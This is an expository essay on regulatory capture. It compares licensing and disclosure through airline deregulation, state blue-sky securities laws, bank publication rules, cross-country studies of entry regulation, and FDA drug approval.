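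Suppose a flight costs $2,000 however many people are on board, and the fare is $40. The flight breaks even with 50 passengers. If the Board raises the fare to $50 to help the airlines, the flight breaks even with 40, and it pays them to add flights until the average plane carries 40. Profits end up where they began, and costs per passenger are higher. Borenstein and Rose call this a "ratchet effect". By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full, whereas Californian airlines had filled more than 71 percent of their seats in the early 1960s. The Board made matters worse by refusing to let airlines with older, slower aircraft charge less.

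Workers probably received some of the money too, though the evidence is weaker. Studies of pay after 1978 suggest that regulation had raised airline wages by 10 to 15 percent. That may be an underestimate, since unions did not lose their strength immediately. Pilots did best, securing a good part of the gains from larger and faster aircraft.

In their defence, the airlines argued that profits on busy routes paid for service to small towns. Edwin Colodny, president of Allegheny Airlines, said in the 1977 debate that fares based on distance alone made such support inevitable, and that many towns would pay more without it. Kennedy answered that his investigators had gone through several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy. Borenstein and Rose give the argument more credit, noting that the Board used profitable new routes to reward airlines for flying poor ones. But by the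 time of the debate, small commuter airlines, which needed no certificate from the Board and received no subsidy, were serving many of the towns that the larger carriers had dropped.

### Was the Board captured?

Levine wrote in 1976 that the airlines had lobbied for the 1938 law for a couple of years and that a lawyer for their trade association had drafted it. He thought reform unlikely because airlines, aircraft makers, regulators and members of Congress all did well enough out of the existing system, and consumers were not organised.

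Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings in 1975 drew wide attention to the lower fares on intrastate routes, which the Board did not regulate. John Robson, whom President Ford had appointed to chair the Board, began to approve discounts. His successor, Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the standard work on regulation, went much further. Most of the large airlines opposed the reform bill, as did their financial advisers and the unions. Albert Casey, president of American Airlines, said in the 1977 debate that uncertainty about the reform had already stopped insurance companies from financing new aircraft. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The Board supported the Act, which phased out its control of routes and fares by 1983 and closed it in 1985.

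Levine's *Revisionism Revised?* (1981) concluded that capture theory could not explain why the Board campaigned for its own abolition, since a captured agency should not do so against the industry that supposedly controlled it. Kahn had a professorship to return to, but other Board members and career staff also came to support abolition. Levine suggested a simpler explanation, that Congress meant well in 1938 but made a mistake. Many people distrusted markets during the Depression, airlines were failing, and few people yet knew what controlling entry would do.

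That account fits the record of 1938 better than that of the next 37 years. Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the bill, told the Senate that it would not freeze any airline's position, and that a second airline could join a route if there was enough traffic for both. Traffic then grew enormously, but the Board still approved no new trunk carrier. This looks like a shift away from what McCarran had promised and towards the incumbents' interest, which is the second of the three things that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

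Their third requirement, proof that the industry caused the shift, is harder to meet. Airlines opposed newcomers at public hearings, as the procedure invited them to, but the Board may have needed no persuading. The law directed it to allow only as much competition as sound development required, and many officials of the time believed that competition was wasteful. Kahn's part in ending the system does not settle the matter, because a president can appoint a reformer to end a mistaken policy as easily as a captured one.

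The low profits are also weaker evidence against capture than they seem. Levine pointed out that surviving on low profits suited managers whose companies would have failed under open competition. On that view, a licence was valuable because it kept an airline in business, even if the airline earned little.

### Entry and fares after 1978

New airlines entered immediately after deregulation. Borenstein and Rose count 47 new entrants by 1984, alongside the 23 airlines that had held authority for regulated jet service. Of the airlines that began interstate flights by 1984, only seven were still flying in 1990 and only two in 2007, one of them Southwest. In 2005, nine of the old airlines still had 66 percent of the domestic market.

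Colodny had predicted that a few large airlines would dominate, and he was partly right. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and two equal rivals score 0.5. The average route scored 0.61 in 1979, fell to 0.43 in 1986 and later settled at about 0.50. Airlines found ways to hold off rivals, such as dominating a hub airport and rewarding frequent flyers, and the government let many of them merge in the 1980s. Even so, the average route remained less concentrated than the Board had left it.

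Fares were already falling before deregulation. After inflation, revenue per passenger-mile dropped by 2.2 percent a year from 1966 to 1976 and by 3.4 percent a year over the following decade. A better comparison is with fares calculated from the cost formula that the Board devised in the 1970s, which the Department of Transportation still updates. In 2005 actual fares were about 30 percent below that level, a saving to passengers that Borenstein and Rose put at roughly $28 billion that year.

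They then show that this figure depends heavily on how full planes are assumed to be. The formula assumes that 55 percent of seats are filled, but by 2005 the share was 77 percent. If 80 percent of costs stay the same however many people fly, carrying 1.4 times as many passengers cuts the cost per passenger to 0.2 + 0.8/1.4, or about 77 percent of the original. A formula fare of $100 becomes $77, against an actual fare of $70, so the gain shrinks from $30 to about $7. That correction probably goes too far, because the Board's own rules largely caused the half-empty planes. The gains were also uneven, since about a quarter of economy passengers in 2005 paid more than the formula fare.

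### The safety licence

Airlines also needed safety certification throughout this period. GAO noted that the Federal Aviation Administration certified aircraft, pilots and mechanics whether or not the Board regulated the airline. Pacific Southwest and Southwest therefore had to satisfy the safety regulator even though they had no certificate from the Board.

The 1978 reform kept safety authority separate from economic authority, and the Department of Transportation still requires an airline to obtain both. The Board's certificate also keeps its old name, but under 49 U.S.C. § 41102 officials must find that the applicant is fit, willing and able, and a domestic airline no longer has to prove that the public needs it.

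Industry representatives had warned that competition would let in unsafe airlines. GAO reported in 1977 that studies had found no link between airlines' profits and their fatality rates, and that even the airlines' trade association agreed that safety was no argument for or against the Board. Borenstein and Rose, writing almost thirty years after the reform, also saw little evidence that economic regulation and safety regulation had much effect on each other.

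The airline case is strong evidence against licences that limit the number of firms. Fares were higher on routes the Board regulated than on comparable routes it did not, and no gain in safety made up for the difference. The case is much weaker evidence about safety licences, because the airlines on both sides of every comparison held one. The entry of 47 new airlines shows that safety licensing need not close a market, since one company passing the test does not stop another from passing. It does not show how many other firms the cost of the safety rules kept out, or how many accidents those rules prevented.

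## Securities and banks under permission and under disclosure

Finance is not a high-risk technology, but it allows a comparison of licensing and disclosure that the airline case could not, because no American airline flew under a disclosure rule alone. From 1911 most American states made companies get an official's permission before selling shares or bonds to the public, and in 1933 Congress chose disclosure for the same activity. Governments have also supervised banks both by giving officials power over them and by making them publish their accounts. In both securities and banking, the danger is that savers lose money to a fraud or a badly run firm.

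### An official's opinion of a share

Joseph Dolley, a small-town banker, became Kansas's bank commissioner in 1909. Ress (2023, *Kansas History*) traces the law Dolley promoted to a former neighbour's report of a land scheme in New Mexico. Dolley surveyed the state's banks, argued that customers were withdrawing deposits to buy securities, and helped the legislature draft the law, which Kansas enacted in 1911. It was the first of the "blue-sky laws", a name usually traced to a judge's remark that some schemes had no more basis than "so many feet of blue sky".

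With a few exceptions, nobody could sell securities in Kansas without the bank commissioner's approval. He had to decide whether "in his judgment [the security] promises a fair return" (Mahoney and Mei, 2025, *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*). This is merit review, in which an official judges whether a product is good enough to be sold, rather than whether the seller describes it truthfully. The company had to give information to the commissioner but not to investors. He could inspect its property and business and charge it for the inspection, including his travel.

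A state that had to approve stock sales could turn down an honest company. In 1924 Missouri's commissioner stopped Continental Gas and Electric, a twelve-year-old firm, from selling at least $5 million of stock to buy control of a Kansas City power company. *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy and Performance* (Agrawal, 2013) reports that the commissioner thought the power company was worth too little to justify the sale.

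It is unclear how many companies Dolley turned away. His office reported in 1912 that it had investigated 1,400 to 1,500 companies and given permits to fewer than 100. Thomas Mulvey, a contemporary, found only 111 applications in the office's records up to April 1913, of which fewer than half (49) succeeded. Ress (2023), in *The Kansas Blue Sky Act of 1911*, also concludes from the fees collected that the office operated on a smaller scale than Dolley claimed. The office closed a Ponzi scheme and two dubious irrigation offerings, but Kansans still fell for a fake railway promotion.

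Twenty-four more states had blue-sky laws by the end of 1913, and every state except Nevada had one by the early 1930s. About half of the early adopters modelled their laws closely on Kansas's. New York, the main financial centre, waited about ten years and then passed a law that let companies sell securities without advance clearance. Maine also required no clearance and only prohibited fraud.

These differences mattered because most lawyers thought a sale fell under the law of the place where the seller accepted the order. If a Kansan posted an order to a New York broker, New York's law usually applied. A company with brokers in New York, Boston or Philadelphia could therefore raise money there without Dolley's approval, but a small Kansas manufacturer that relied on local savers needed it.

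### Progressives and small banks

Dolley said the law protected widows and farmers from fraud. According to the Legal History Blog (2009), he also said it kept "Kansas money in Kansas", where the money would help farmers and small businesses instead of New York speculators. Mahoney and Mei add that his public statements show he believed competition from securities made banks less profitable and so less stable. In 1991 the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued that small banks had lobbied for the laws to stop securities salesmen taking their deposits.

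*The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* (Mahoney, 2003) tested this against the alternatives with an event history analysis, which estimates how a state's characteristics affect its chance of adopting a law at a given time. Strong progressive lobbies best predicted whether a state adopted a law. The type of law depended more on how common small banks were where they competed with securities salesmen. Mahoney also found that stricter laws raised small banks' profits. The pattern resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, in that reformers pushed for a law and bankers gained from its details.

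The profits alone would be weak evidence, because banking was growing anyway. According to a note from the University of Virginia, the large national banks, which had opposed the laws, also grew, and their average individual deposits rose by more than 25 percent between 1914 and 1916, partly because of wartime money from Europe. The link between small banks and strict laws is harder to explain by general growth in banking.

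Merit review of securities benefited banks because bank deposits and mining shares competed for the same savings. It gave banks what Stigler called control over substitutes. In Kansas, Dolley judged the shares and was also responsible for the health of the banks. His statements make his motive unusually clear, but he was an official, and Carpenter and Moss's standard requires proof that the industry itself brought about the shift. The statistics show where strict laws appeared, but not what the bankers did to get them. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* recounts that securities firms challenged the state laws in court under the US Constitution.

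### Factory capital after the laws

Nobody counted the companies that merit review kept from raising money. Mahoney and Mei looked for indirect evidence of them in the capital that each state's manufacturers employed. The federal census recorded this capital every five years from 1899 to 1919 as the sum of fixed assets, inventories and money owed by customers.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how capital changed in states that adopted a law with how it changed in states that had not. This method assumes that capital would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the laws. That is doubtful here because states without early laws started with about two and a half times as much manufacturing capital and were pulling further ahead before 1911. The study therefore adjusts for railway density, school spending and coal production, which help explain growth, and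 for progressive legislation and average bank size, which help predict which states adopted a law.

After these adjustments, manufacturing capital was about 24 percent lower in the states with laws than it would otherwise have been (log estimate −0.279, standard error 0.135). The effect came mainly from the 25 states that adopted laws by 1913. It was smaller and not statistically significant for the five that did so between 1914 and 1918.

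The estimates for individual years make this result less certain than it looks. The figures before 1911 measure how far the early adopters fell behind in each five-year period. The 1919 figure covers the whole decade after 1909, so subtracting the 1914 figure from it gives the figure for 1914 to 1919.

| Period | Early adopters' shortfall in growth | Law in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1904 | 18% | No |
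| 1904–1909 | 14% | No |
| 1909–1914 | 16% | From 1911–13 |
| 1914–1919 | 21% | Yes |

The early adopters were therefore falling behind at nearly the same pace before they had any law. Both earlier figures are imprecise, and Mahoney and Mei report that a joint test could not distinguish the pre-law differences from zero (p = 0.17). But that result is weak evidence against an earlier trend, because the estimated trend is about as large as the effect.

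Mahoney and Mei's study of Kansas deals with the problem better. They built a "synthetic Kansas", a weighted average of states without a law whose manufacturing capital per person had followed the same path before 1911. It was half Mississippi, a fifth Indiana, a fifth Nevada and a tenth Minnesota. In 1904 the real Kansas stood at 58.1 and the synthetic one at 58.6. By 1914 the real figure was 16 percent below the synthetic one. They then repeated the test on 21 other states as if each had adopted the law, and none showed as large a gap relative to how closely it had matched its synthetic version earlier. The result rests on a single census after the law, though, and an unrelated bad year for Kansas industry could have produced some of it.

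Two further tests support the same conclusion. Among 18 states that adopted laws after 1917 or not at all, dividends received by residents fell by about a fifth after adoption. Business failures rose by 2.6 a year for every 1,000 establishments, compared with an average of 9 in 1909. Merit review seems to have left some firms short of money. The number of businesses did not change, so there is little sign that merit review reduced the number of competitors and no sign that firms moved away.

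Permission rules could give incumbents an advantage without capture or any request from them. Mahoney and Mei point out that officials are blamed for investors' losses when they approve a fraud, but not for factories that are never built because they refused approval. Such officials will refuse too often, and will find it easier to refuse an unknown company than a large one whose shares already trade.

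### The gains of listed mining companies

Agrawal reached a more favourable conclusion about the same laws. He followed 152 mining companies between 1899 and 1918 and compared those in states that had passed a law with those in states that had not yet. Mining had a reputation for fraud, so he expected investor protection to matter most there.

After a law passed, the average company issued 10 to 14 percent more shares, and its assets grew by at least 19 percent. Dividends rose by 6 to 13 percentage points as a share of sales. Profitability improved two years later, a plausible delay for mining companies, which must find and extract ore before selling it. Courts struck down the first laws of Michigan and West Virginia, passed in 1913, and both states replaced them in 1915. Dividends and share issues in those two states changed only after the second laws, which suggests that the laws caused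 the changes, rather than a coincidental mining boom. Share valuations, however, rose from 1913, and Agrawal suggests that investors expected a valid law to follow.

His result for Maine matters most for the choice between permission and disclosure. Maine punished fraud but did not screen securities, and its companies gained about as much as the others. He concluded that the benefit came from investors' right to recover money lost to fraud, not from an official's advance approval. The test covers 24 companies and assumes that many of their shareholders lived in the state that chartered them.

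Agrawal also considered whether mining companies had lobbied for the laws to keep out rivals. If they had succeeded, output should have fallen and prices risen. Instead, silver output per company rose by about 55 percent and gold output nearly doubled, with no clear rise in prices. In 12 states with data, the number of new companies did not fall after the laws, and their authorised capital rose.

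His evidence is partly compatible with Mahoney and Mei's. The mining companies were large and old enough to appear in investors' manuals, and they could win approval or sell shares elsewhere more easily than a new firm could. The output figures come from the same established companies, so they do not show what happened to smaller ones. Mahoney and Mei object to the figures on new companies because authorised capital is the amount stated in a company's charter, which need not match the money invested. But the number of businesses held steady in both studies, which is evidence against the idea that merit review closed markets as the Civil Aeronautics Board did.

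Many states kept merit review despite the arguments against it. Campbell, a legal scholar, cites a federal report that about 40 states still practised it in 1997. China replaced permission with registration for new share listings in early 2023, then announced stricter control in March 2024. According to Mahoney and Mei, the stricter policy allows new issues only when the market can absorb them, a test of need much like the Board's for airlines.

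### Secrecy in the disclosure law of 1933

President Roosevelt's advisers considered merit review when they drafted the federal Securities Act of 1933 but rejected it in favour of a British model. Companies selling securities to the public had to file a registration statement that investors could read. Officials could object to omissions but not to the quality of the investment. The Act left buyers to judge whether a share promised a fair return, a judgment that Kansas had left to officials.

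Paul Mahoney disputed the long-held scholarly view that the Act was a clear case of regulation in the public interest in *The Political Economy of the Securities Act of 1933* (2001). According to the University of Virginia School of Law, where he teaches, his doubts began when he was practicing law, with the Act's rules against "gun jumping", which limit what a company may say about an offering before it files. He observed that companies had always given buyers some information and that the Act introduced the secrecy.

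Mahoney's explanation depends on how investment banks sold securities in the 1920s. A wholesale bank bought a whole issue from the company and passed it to many retail dealers, who sold it to the public. The wholesaler wanted all the dealers to start at the same time, because a dealer who jumped the gun by starting early could take the others' customers. But it had no practical way to enforce this. Meanwhile, newer firms that did both wholesaling and retailing were gaining market share. Mahoney found the wholesalers' trade association discussing gun jumping five years before the Securities Act of 1933. The Act made it illegal to publicise an offering early or to agree to sell before the official date. Afterwards, the established wholesalers recovered the share they had lost, and many of the newer firms disappeared.

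The trade association's records make this accusation of capture stronger than most, because they show that the industry asked for a particular restriction before it became law. It is less clear that the wholesalers' wishes shaped the law, since a drafter could have chosen a waiting period for another reason, such as giving investors time to read. It is also less clear that the law destroyed the newer firms, since the Depression had wrecked the market for new securities by 1933 and could have destroyed them by itself.

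If Mahoney is right, a disclosure law protected incumbents through its accompanying rules on timing and publicity, not through the duty to disclose. He concluded that someone with influence over a statute's technical details can profit from it, however sensible its aim. Outsiders can easily see and oppose a limit on the number of firms, but few members of the public would notice a rule on when a dealer may telephone a customer.

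### Bank accounts in the local newspaper

American banks offer an earlier test of disclosure. Between 1863 and 1914, states gradually began to require the banks they chartered to publish financial statements in local newspapers. Most states also sent examiners to inspect these banks, usually starting at the same time or later. National banks operated in the same towns under federal rules that already required both.

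Granja (2013), in *Disclosure Regulation in the Commercial Banking Industry*, measured how the gap in failure rates between state and national banks changed after a state adopted a publication rule. He compared the two because a local shock such as a failed harvest would hurt both. Using failures from 1892 to 1913, he estimated that publication cut the yearly failure rate of state banks by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The upper figure cannot be taken literally, since the average rate before the rules was only 1.8 percent. States with very few banks distort it, and without them the reduction was about one point, which is still large.

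Examinations brought no further improvement. Granja suggests that repeated meetings between examiners and bankers may have led to capture, but he has no direct evidence. The separate effect of examinations is also hard to measure because most states introduced them alongside publication or soon after, and legislatures often changed other banking rules at the same time.

Publication let depositors punish a weak bank by withdrawing their money, and bank officers swore to the statements, so lying in them was perjury. This fits the model of hidden information, in which a captured agency cannot conceal what the public can read. Publication also made entry easier, because sworn accounts help a new banker whom nobody in town knows to attract deposits. In the earlier pricing model, by contrast, a disclosure rule could only add to a new firm's costs. Granja found about 15 percent more banks per person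 after publication rules took effect, and interest rates on loans about one percentage point lower.

If disclosure helped new banks, established lenders should have opposed it. In 1888, voters in Illinois and Michigan voted on new banking laws. Support was lower in counties with many private banks, which were unregulated and relied on their owners' reputations, and in counties where a few people owned most of the farmland. Large landowners often lent to smaller farmers and would have lost business to new banks. However, the votes were not purely about disclosure, because the laws also set up inspection of state banks. Publication was at most a secondary issue in Illinois, where an older reporting rule had gone unenforced.

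### Permits and corruption in 85 countries

Comparisons between countries cover more kinds of government, but they make cause and effect harder to separate. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer measured the number of official procedures, the time and the fees required for a standard new company to operate legally in 85 countries. Countries with heavier requirements had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and their public and private goods were no better.

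Private-interest theory would predict this, but the cause could run the other way. Corrupt officials may invent procedures so that they can charge for speeding them up. Weak courts could also produce both the corruption and the paperwork. The count also mixes real permissions with simple filings, and opening an ordinary business is much less dangerous than selling a new drug.

### Supervisors' powers and honest lending

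*Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, working paper 2005, journal version 2006) compared the two approaches directly. It used a 1999 survey that asked firms whether corrupt bank officials were an obstacle to their business, on a scale from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (a major one). Of the more than 2,500 firms studied, in 37 countries, about 65 percent saw no obstacle and 8 percent saw a major one. The average answer was 1.03 in Canada and 3.14 in Thailand.

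They set these answers against two indices of national policy, each of which combines a list of yes-or-no questions into a single score.

- Supervisory power draws on 14 questions about what officials may do to a bank, such as replacing its managers, stopping its dividends or overriding its shareholders' rights.
- Private monitoring draws on nine questions about whether outsiders can judge a bank and have a reason to. They cover directors' legal liability for false information, compulsory audits and the absence of deposit insurance, which would leave depositors with less to fear from a bad bank.

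The study controlled for each firm's size, owners and industry, and for inflation, growth and the size of the banking system in its country. Firms reported more corruption in countries where supervisors had more power. Moving a country from the 25th to the 75th percentile of supervisory power raised the chance that a firm reported corruption as a major obstacle from 6.8 to 9.2 percent. The same move in private monitoring lowered that chance from 11.1 to 4.9 percent.

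Firms' opinions are subjective, and a struggling firm may blame its bank. Beck and colleagues therefore controlled for each firm's answer to a general question about access to finance, which should capture such pessimism, and the results held.

Reverse causation is more troublesome. A single firm cannot change national policy, but a government facing widespread corruption in its banks might respond by giving supervisors more power. To address this, Beck and colleagues used instruments, which are variables that help predict a country's policy but should affect lending only through that policy. Their instruments were latitude, ethnic diversity and the share of years since 1776 in which the country had been independent. Both results held with these instruments. The instruments are open to question, though, because a country's colonial history could also have shaped its courts and the honesty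 of its civil service, and either would affect lending directly.

The finding about power is also fragile because powerful supervisors were most common in countries with weak courts, ineffective governments and general corruption. When Beck and colleagues controlled for any one of these, the link between supervisory power and corrupt lending was no longer statistically significant. The evidence therefore does not establish that power corrupts lending, but more power did not make lending more honest in any version of the analysis. The result for private monitoring held up under the same controls.

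### Courts, independence and the limits of the comparison

Published accounts are useful only if someone can act on them. To test this, Beck and colleagues let the effect of private monitoring vary with the strength of the rule of law, R, a score for the quality of courts and contract enforcement to which they added 5 so that every value was positive. In their estimate, the effect of a small increase in private monitoring on reported corruption was

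1.38 − 0.34R

which becomes negative when R exceeds about 4.1. Only Kenya, Guatemala and Nigeria fell below that point, and for them the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 22 countries with the strongest rule of law, private monitoring clearly reduced corruption. In the 12 between, it seemed to help but the estimates were imprecise. Disclosure therefore depends on public institutions too, since courts have to punish false accounts and officials have to make banks publish them.

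An earlier version of the study, *Bank Supervision and Corporate Finance* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2003), covered almost 5,000 firms in 49 countries and also measured how independent supervisors were of the government and of the banks. Where supervisors were powerful, firms had more trouble raising money and relied more on special connections. The effect was weaker where supervisors were more independent, and it vanished at the highest levels of independence. The later paper covers fewer countries and uses only the indices of supervisory power and private monitoring, so the finding about independence rests on the earlier version.

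The comparison with licensing is imperfect in both versions. Supervisory power measures officials' discretion over banks that are already open, not their control of entry. Much of the abuse discussed in the two studies also differs from capture by an industry. A politician who makes a supervisor pressure banks to lend to the politician's friends is using the regulator against the banks as much as for them. Independence from ministers would protect against that, but an independent supervisor may still depend on the banks for information and future jobs.

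## Approval and adverse-event reporting for medicines and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both licensing and disclosure, deciding which medicines and devices may go on sale and collecting reports of the harm they do afterwards. Drug approval, the model for proposals to create an "FDA for AI", is one of the most cited examples of regulation that favours large firms. Daniel Carpenter, who helped set the standard of proof for capture, has shown that a regulator could give large firms this advantage without acting on their behalf. The reporting rules for devices raise suspicion of corrosive capture, because until 2019 the FDA let manufacturers keep about six million reports out of its public database.

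### Proof of safety, then proof of effect

*Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that discovery and laboratory testing of a new medicine can take six years and trials in people another nine. The company then files a new drug application, and the FDA's review can take more than a year.

Before 1962, an application to sell a new drug had to show only that the drug was safe for its suggested use, and the FDA had 180 days to block it. From 1959, a Senate antitrust subcommittee under Estes Kefauver heard claims that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs and selling them at high prices with exaggerated promises. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept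 thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

The 1962 amendments made two main changes.

- A company had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, meaning that it did what the company claimed. Congress also removed the time limit, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA was satisfied.
- A company had to submit its plans for trials in people, and the FDA could change or stop them.

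The test of effectiveness resembles a check on truthfulness, because the FDA uses it to judge whether the company's claims about a drug are true. But the agency applies the test before sale, and the company can't sell the drug while that is uncertain.

### Fewer new drugs, and fewer from small firms

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He assumed that firms want more formulas when the market is larger, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. He estimated from the figures for 1948 to 1962 that they closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. His model projected 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the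 whole fall to the amendments.

Keeping useless drugs off the market would benefit patients, but keeping out a useful one can hurt them more than misleading advertising does. Suppose a pill costs $4, and a patient misled by advertising buys six when an informed patient would buy four. If demand at price p is 10 − p for the misled patient and 8 − p for the informed one, the two extra pills are worth $2 less than they cost, and the first four are worth $8 more than they cost. Accurate information would leave the misled patient $2 better off, while keeping the pill off the market would leave them $6 worse off.

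Peltzman used sales to estimate the size of such mistakes. If companies had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs introduced in that period should have weakened as doctors gained experience with them, relative to demand for drugs that had passed the new tests. He concluded that the benefits lost far exceeded the waste avoided, with a net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

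According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, policymakers gave this kind of research an "exceedingly chilly reception". There are good reasons to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. His forecast rests on 15 yearly observations and implies that the law cut new drugs by 66 percent in 1966–71, whereas a comparison with Britain suggests 54 percent. Peltzman replied that this comparison understates the law's effect, because British firms also sold in America and so developed fewer drugs when American rules became stricter. The size of the decline also depends on which drugs are counted. The share of prescriptions going to important new drugs fell from 1.58 to 0.57 percent, but only from 1.77 to 1.18 percent if diuretics and oral contraceptives are included.

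The assumption that doctors learn a drug's value from experience is harder to defend. Many patients would recover without treatment, and their doctors may credit the drug. Steady sales of a useless drug would then look like evidence that it worked. The article also leaves out the law's effect on safety, which Peltzman examined elsewhere. Still, the fall in new drugs is too large for these objections to explain away entirely.

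Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared the law's effects on American firms of different sizes, using British productivity trends as a control. Smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had moderate declines but apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than they lost in research. Peltzman's point about British firms applies here too, since a control group that also sold in America was partly subject to the same law. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

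These gains don't show that large firms captured the law. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry itself brought about the change, and the law's origins in a hostile Senate investigation and a drug disaster are poor evidence of that. But large firms could still have captured the agency that applied the law, and several studies had found that the FDA approved their drugs faster.

### A regulator that guards its reputation

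Carpenter's (2004) model in *Protection without Capture* predicts that a regulator would favour larger and older firms even if all firms had equal political influence and products of equal quality.

1. A drug harms µ people a year. The FDA doesn't know µ, so it starts from the average for new drugs and revises its estimate as trial results arrive.
2. Approval brings the FDA a political payoff, A, because patients want the drug. It also damages the agency's reputation in proportion to the harm. At a discount rate of δ, harm of µ every year costs µ/δ in total, so an agency that knew µ would approve whenever µ was below δA. If A is 200 and δ is 5 percent, it would approve any drug that harmed fewer than 10 people a year.
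3. Because the FDA is unsure of µ, it can gain by waiting for more data. It also can't undo a bad approval, since a recall draws attention to the mistake. It therefore approves only when its estimate falls some margin below 10, and the margin shrinks as evidence accumulates.
4. Some firms are more careful than others, and the FDA learns about each firm from its earlier drugs. It is less uncertain about a firm it knows, so it needs a smaller margin and approves sooner.

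Familiarity can even outweigh a slightly bad record. In the model, uncertainty about a firm, measured as a variance, is 1 for an unknown firm and 1/(1 + M) for a firm with M approved drugs, or 0.2 after four. Suppose drugs and a year of trial results each have a variance of 1, and the margin is the square of the remaining uncertainty. After a year, the margin is 0.44 for the newcomer and 0.30 for the firm with four approved drugs. If their trial results are identical, the familiar firm wins approval first as long as its record is no more than about 0.3 standard deviations worse than average.

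Being first to treat a disease is another advantage, because patients who already have a treatment put less pressure on the FDA. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug helps 40 percent of those still untreated. The first drug helps 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. Even if the second drug helped 60 percent, it would help only 36,000 people, so the FDA would have less reason to hurry its approval even though it is the better drug. Unlike this example, the full model includes the agency's expectations about drugs still in development. Large firms benefit if, as Carpenter argues, they tend to reach new diseases first.

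In Carpenter's model, a firm's political influence can also raise the regulator's payoff from approving its drugs. Capture and reputation can therefore operate together, and evidence of one does not rule out the other.

### Telling capture from familiarity

Both explanations predict faster approval for large firms, so researchers have to look at which large firms benefit and why. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Most earlier studies left out drugs the FDA had not approved, which hid much of large firms' advantage. With those drugs included, a firm with $43 billion in sales could expect approval about two years sooner than a firm with none.

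| Test | Expected under capture | Expected under reputation and learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare firms with equal numbers of past applications | Size matters as much as before | Size matters less | Effect of size fell by about 30% |
| Foreign firms | Slower | No clear prediction | About two months faster |
| Firms about 51 years older | Faster | No clear prediction | About three months slower |
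| Firms that lobby more | Faster | No effect | No consistent effect |
| Diseases with 289 more newspaper stories | No clear prediction | Faster | About nine months faster |

Carpenter and colleagues attributed 30 to 55 percent of the large-firm advantage to familiarity, and as much as 70 percent to familiarity and the politics of disease together. Influence could account for some of the rest. They used lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 for the whole period, and one of their indirect measures of lobbying was still linked to faster approval after they added other controls. Their sample included only drugs that reached the FDA, so it missed small companies that gave up earlier.

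Well-funded patient groups were linked to faster approval mainly for diseases that already had many drugs. This contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that the first drug's lead over later ones would be larger where patients were better organised.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, Carpenter and five others, 2010) examined how order of entry related to approval times for 1,080 drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006. Later entrants waited longer, by 3.6 months for each standard deviation in the log of their order of entry. The gap depended on the disease and not on the firm, which favours patient pressure over capture as the explanation. However, the sample contained only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, a restriction that Carpenter and colleagues had criticised in earlier research.

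A study of 884 applications from 1990 to 2004, quoted in the blog post *FDA Serves Status*, found that drugs from firms with the highest scientific standing spent about 200 fewer days in review than drugs from firms of median standing. The advantage had little to do with the drug's quality. This fits Carpenter's account of an agency that relies on what it knows about a firm, but an applicant with a better drug and no reputation still waits longer.

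The clearest test would compare a well-connected firm that is new to the FDA with a firm that has submitted many drugs but has little political influence. The well-connected firm should win approval sooner if capture is the explanation, and the experienced firm should if learning is. Staff turnover offers another test. Carpenter suggested that experienced officials take their knowledge of particular firms with them when they leave, which should hurt large companies less because their reputations are public.

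### Fees, deadlines and safety after approval

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA a stronger incentive to avoid delays. Companies pay for the review of their applications, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency aims to decide most applications by a deadline. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter traced the flaws in drug review to legislation meant to balance safety against speed, rather than to greedy manufacturers or an inept agency.

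In his model, a deadline makes the agency decide with less evidence than it would choose to have. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to run into safety problems later. Other research on review speed is mixed. Some observational studies link shorter reviews to more adverse events, but the FDA also speeds up reviews of drugs for serious diseases, and those drugs may be riskier however long the review takes.

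The fees that drug companies pay the FDA give them influence mainly because the law that sets the fees must be renewed every five years, and the FDA negotiates the new terms, including deadlines, with the companies. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the FDA earns nothing extra by approving it. Patients had also demanded faster decisions, most visibly during the AIDS epidemic, so quicker review alone is not evidence of corrosive capture.

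It is unclear whether the fees changed the position of small firms. Carpenter and colleagues cite work by the economist Mary Olson that found the large-firm advantage had disappeared in later years. In their own sample, that advantage was almost the same before and after 1992, but the effect of past applications halved. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. A small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application, which removes part of the barrier.

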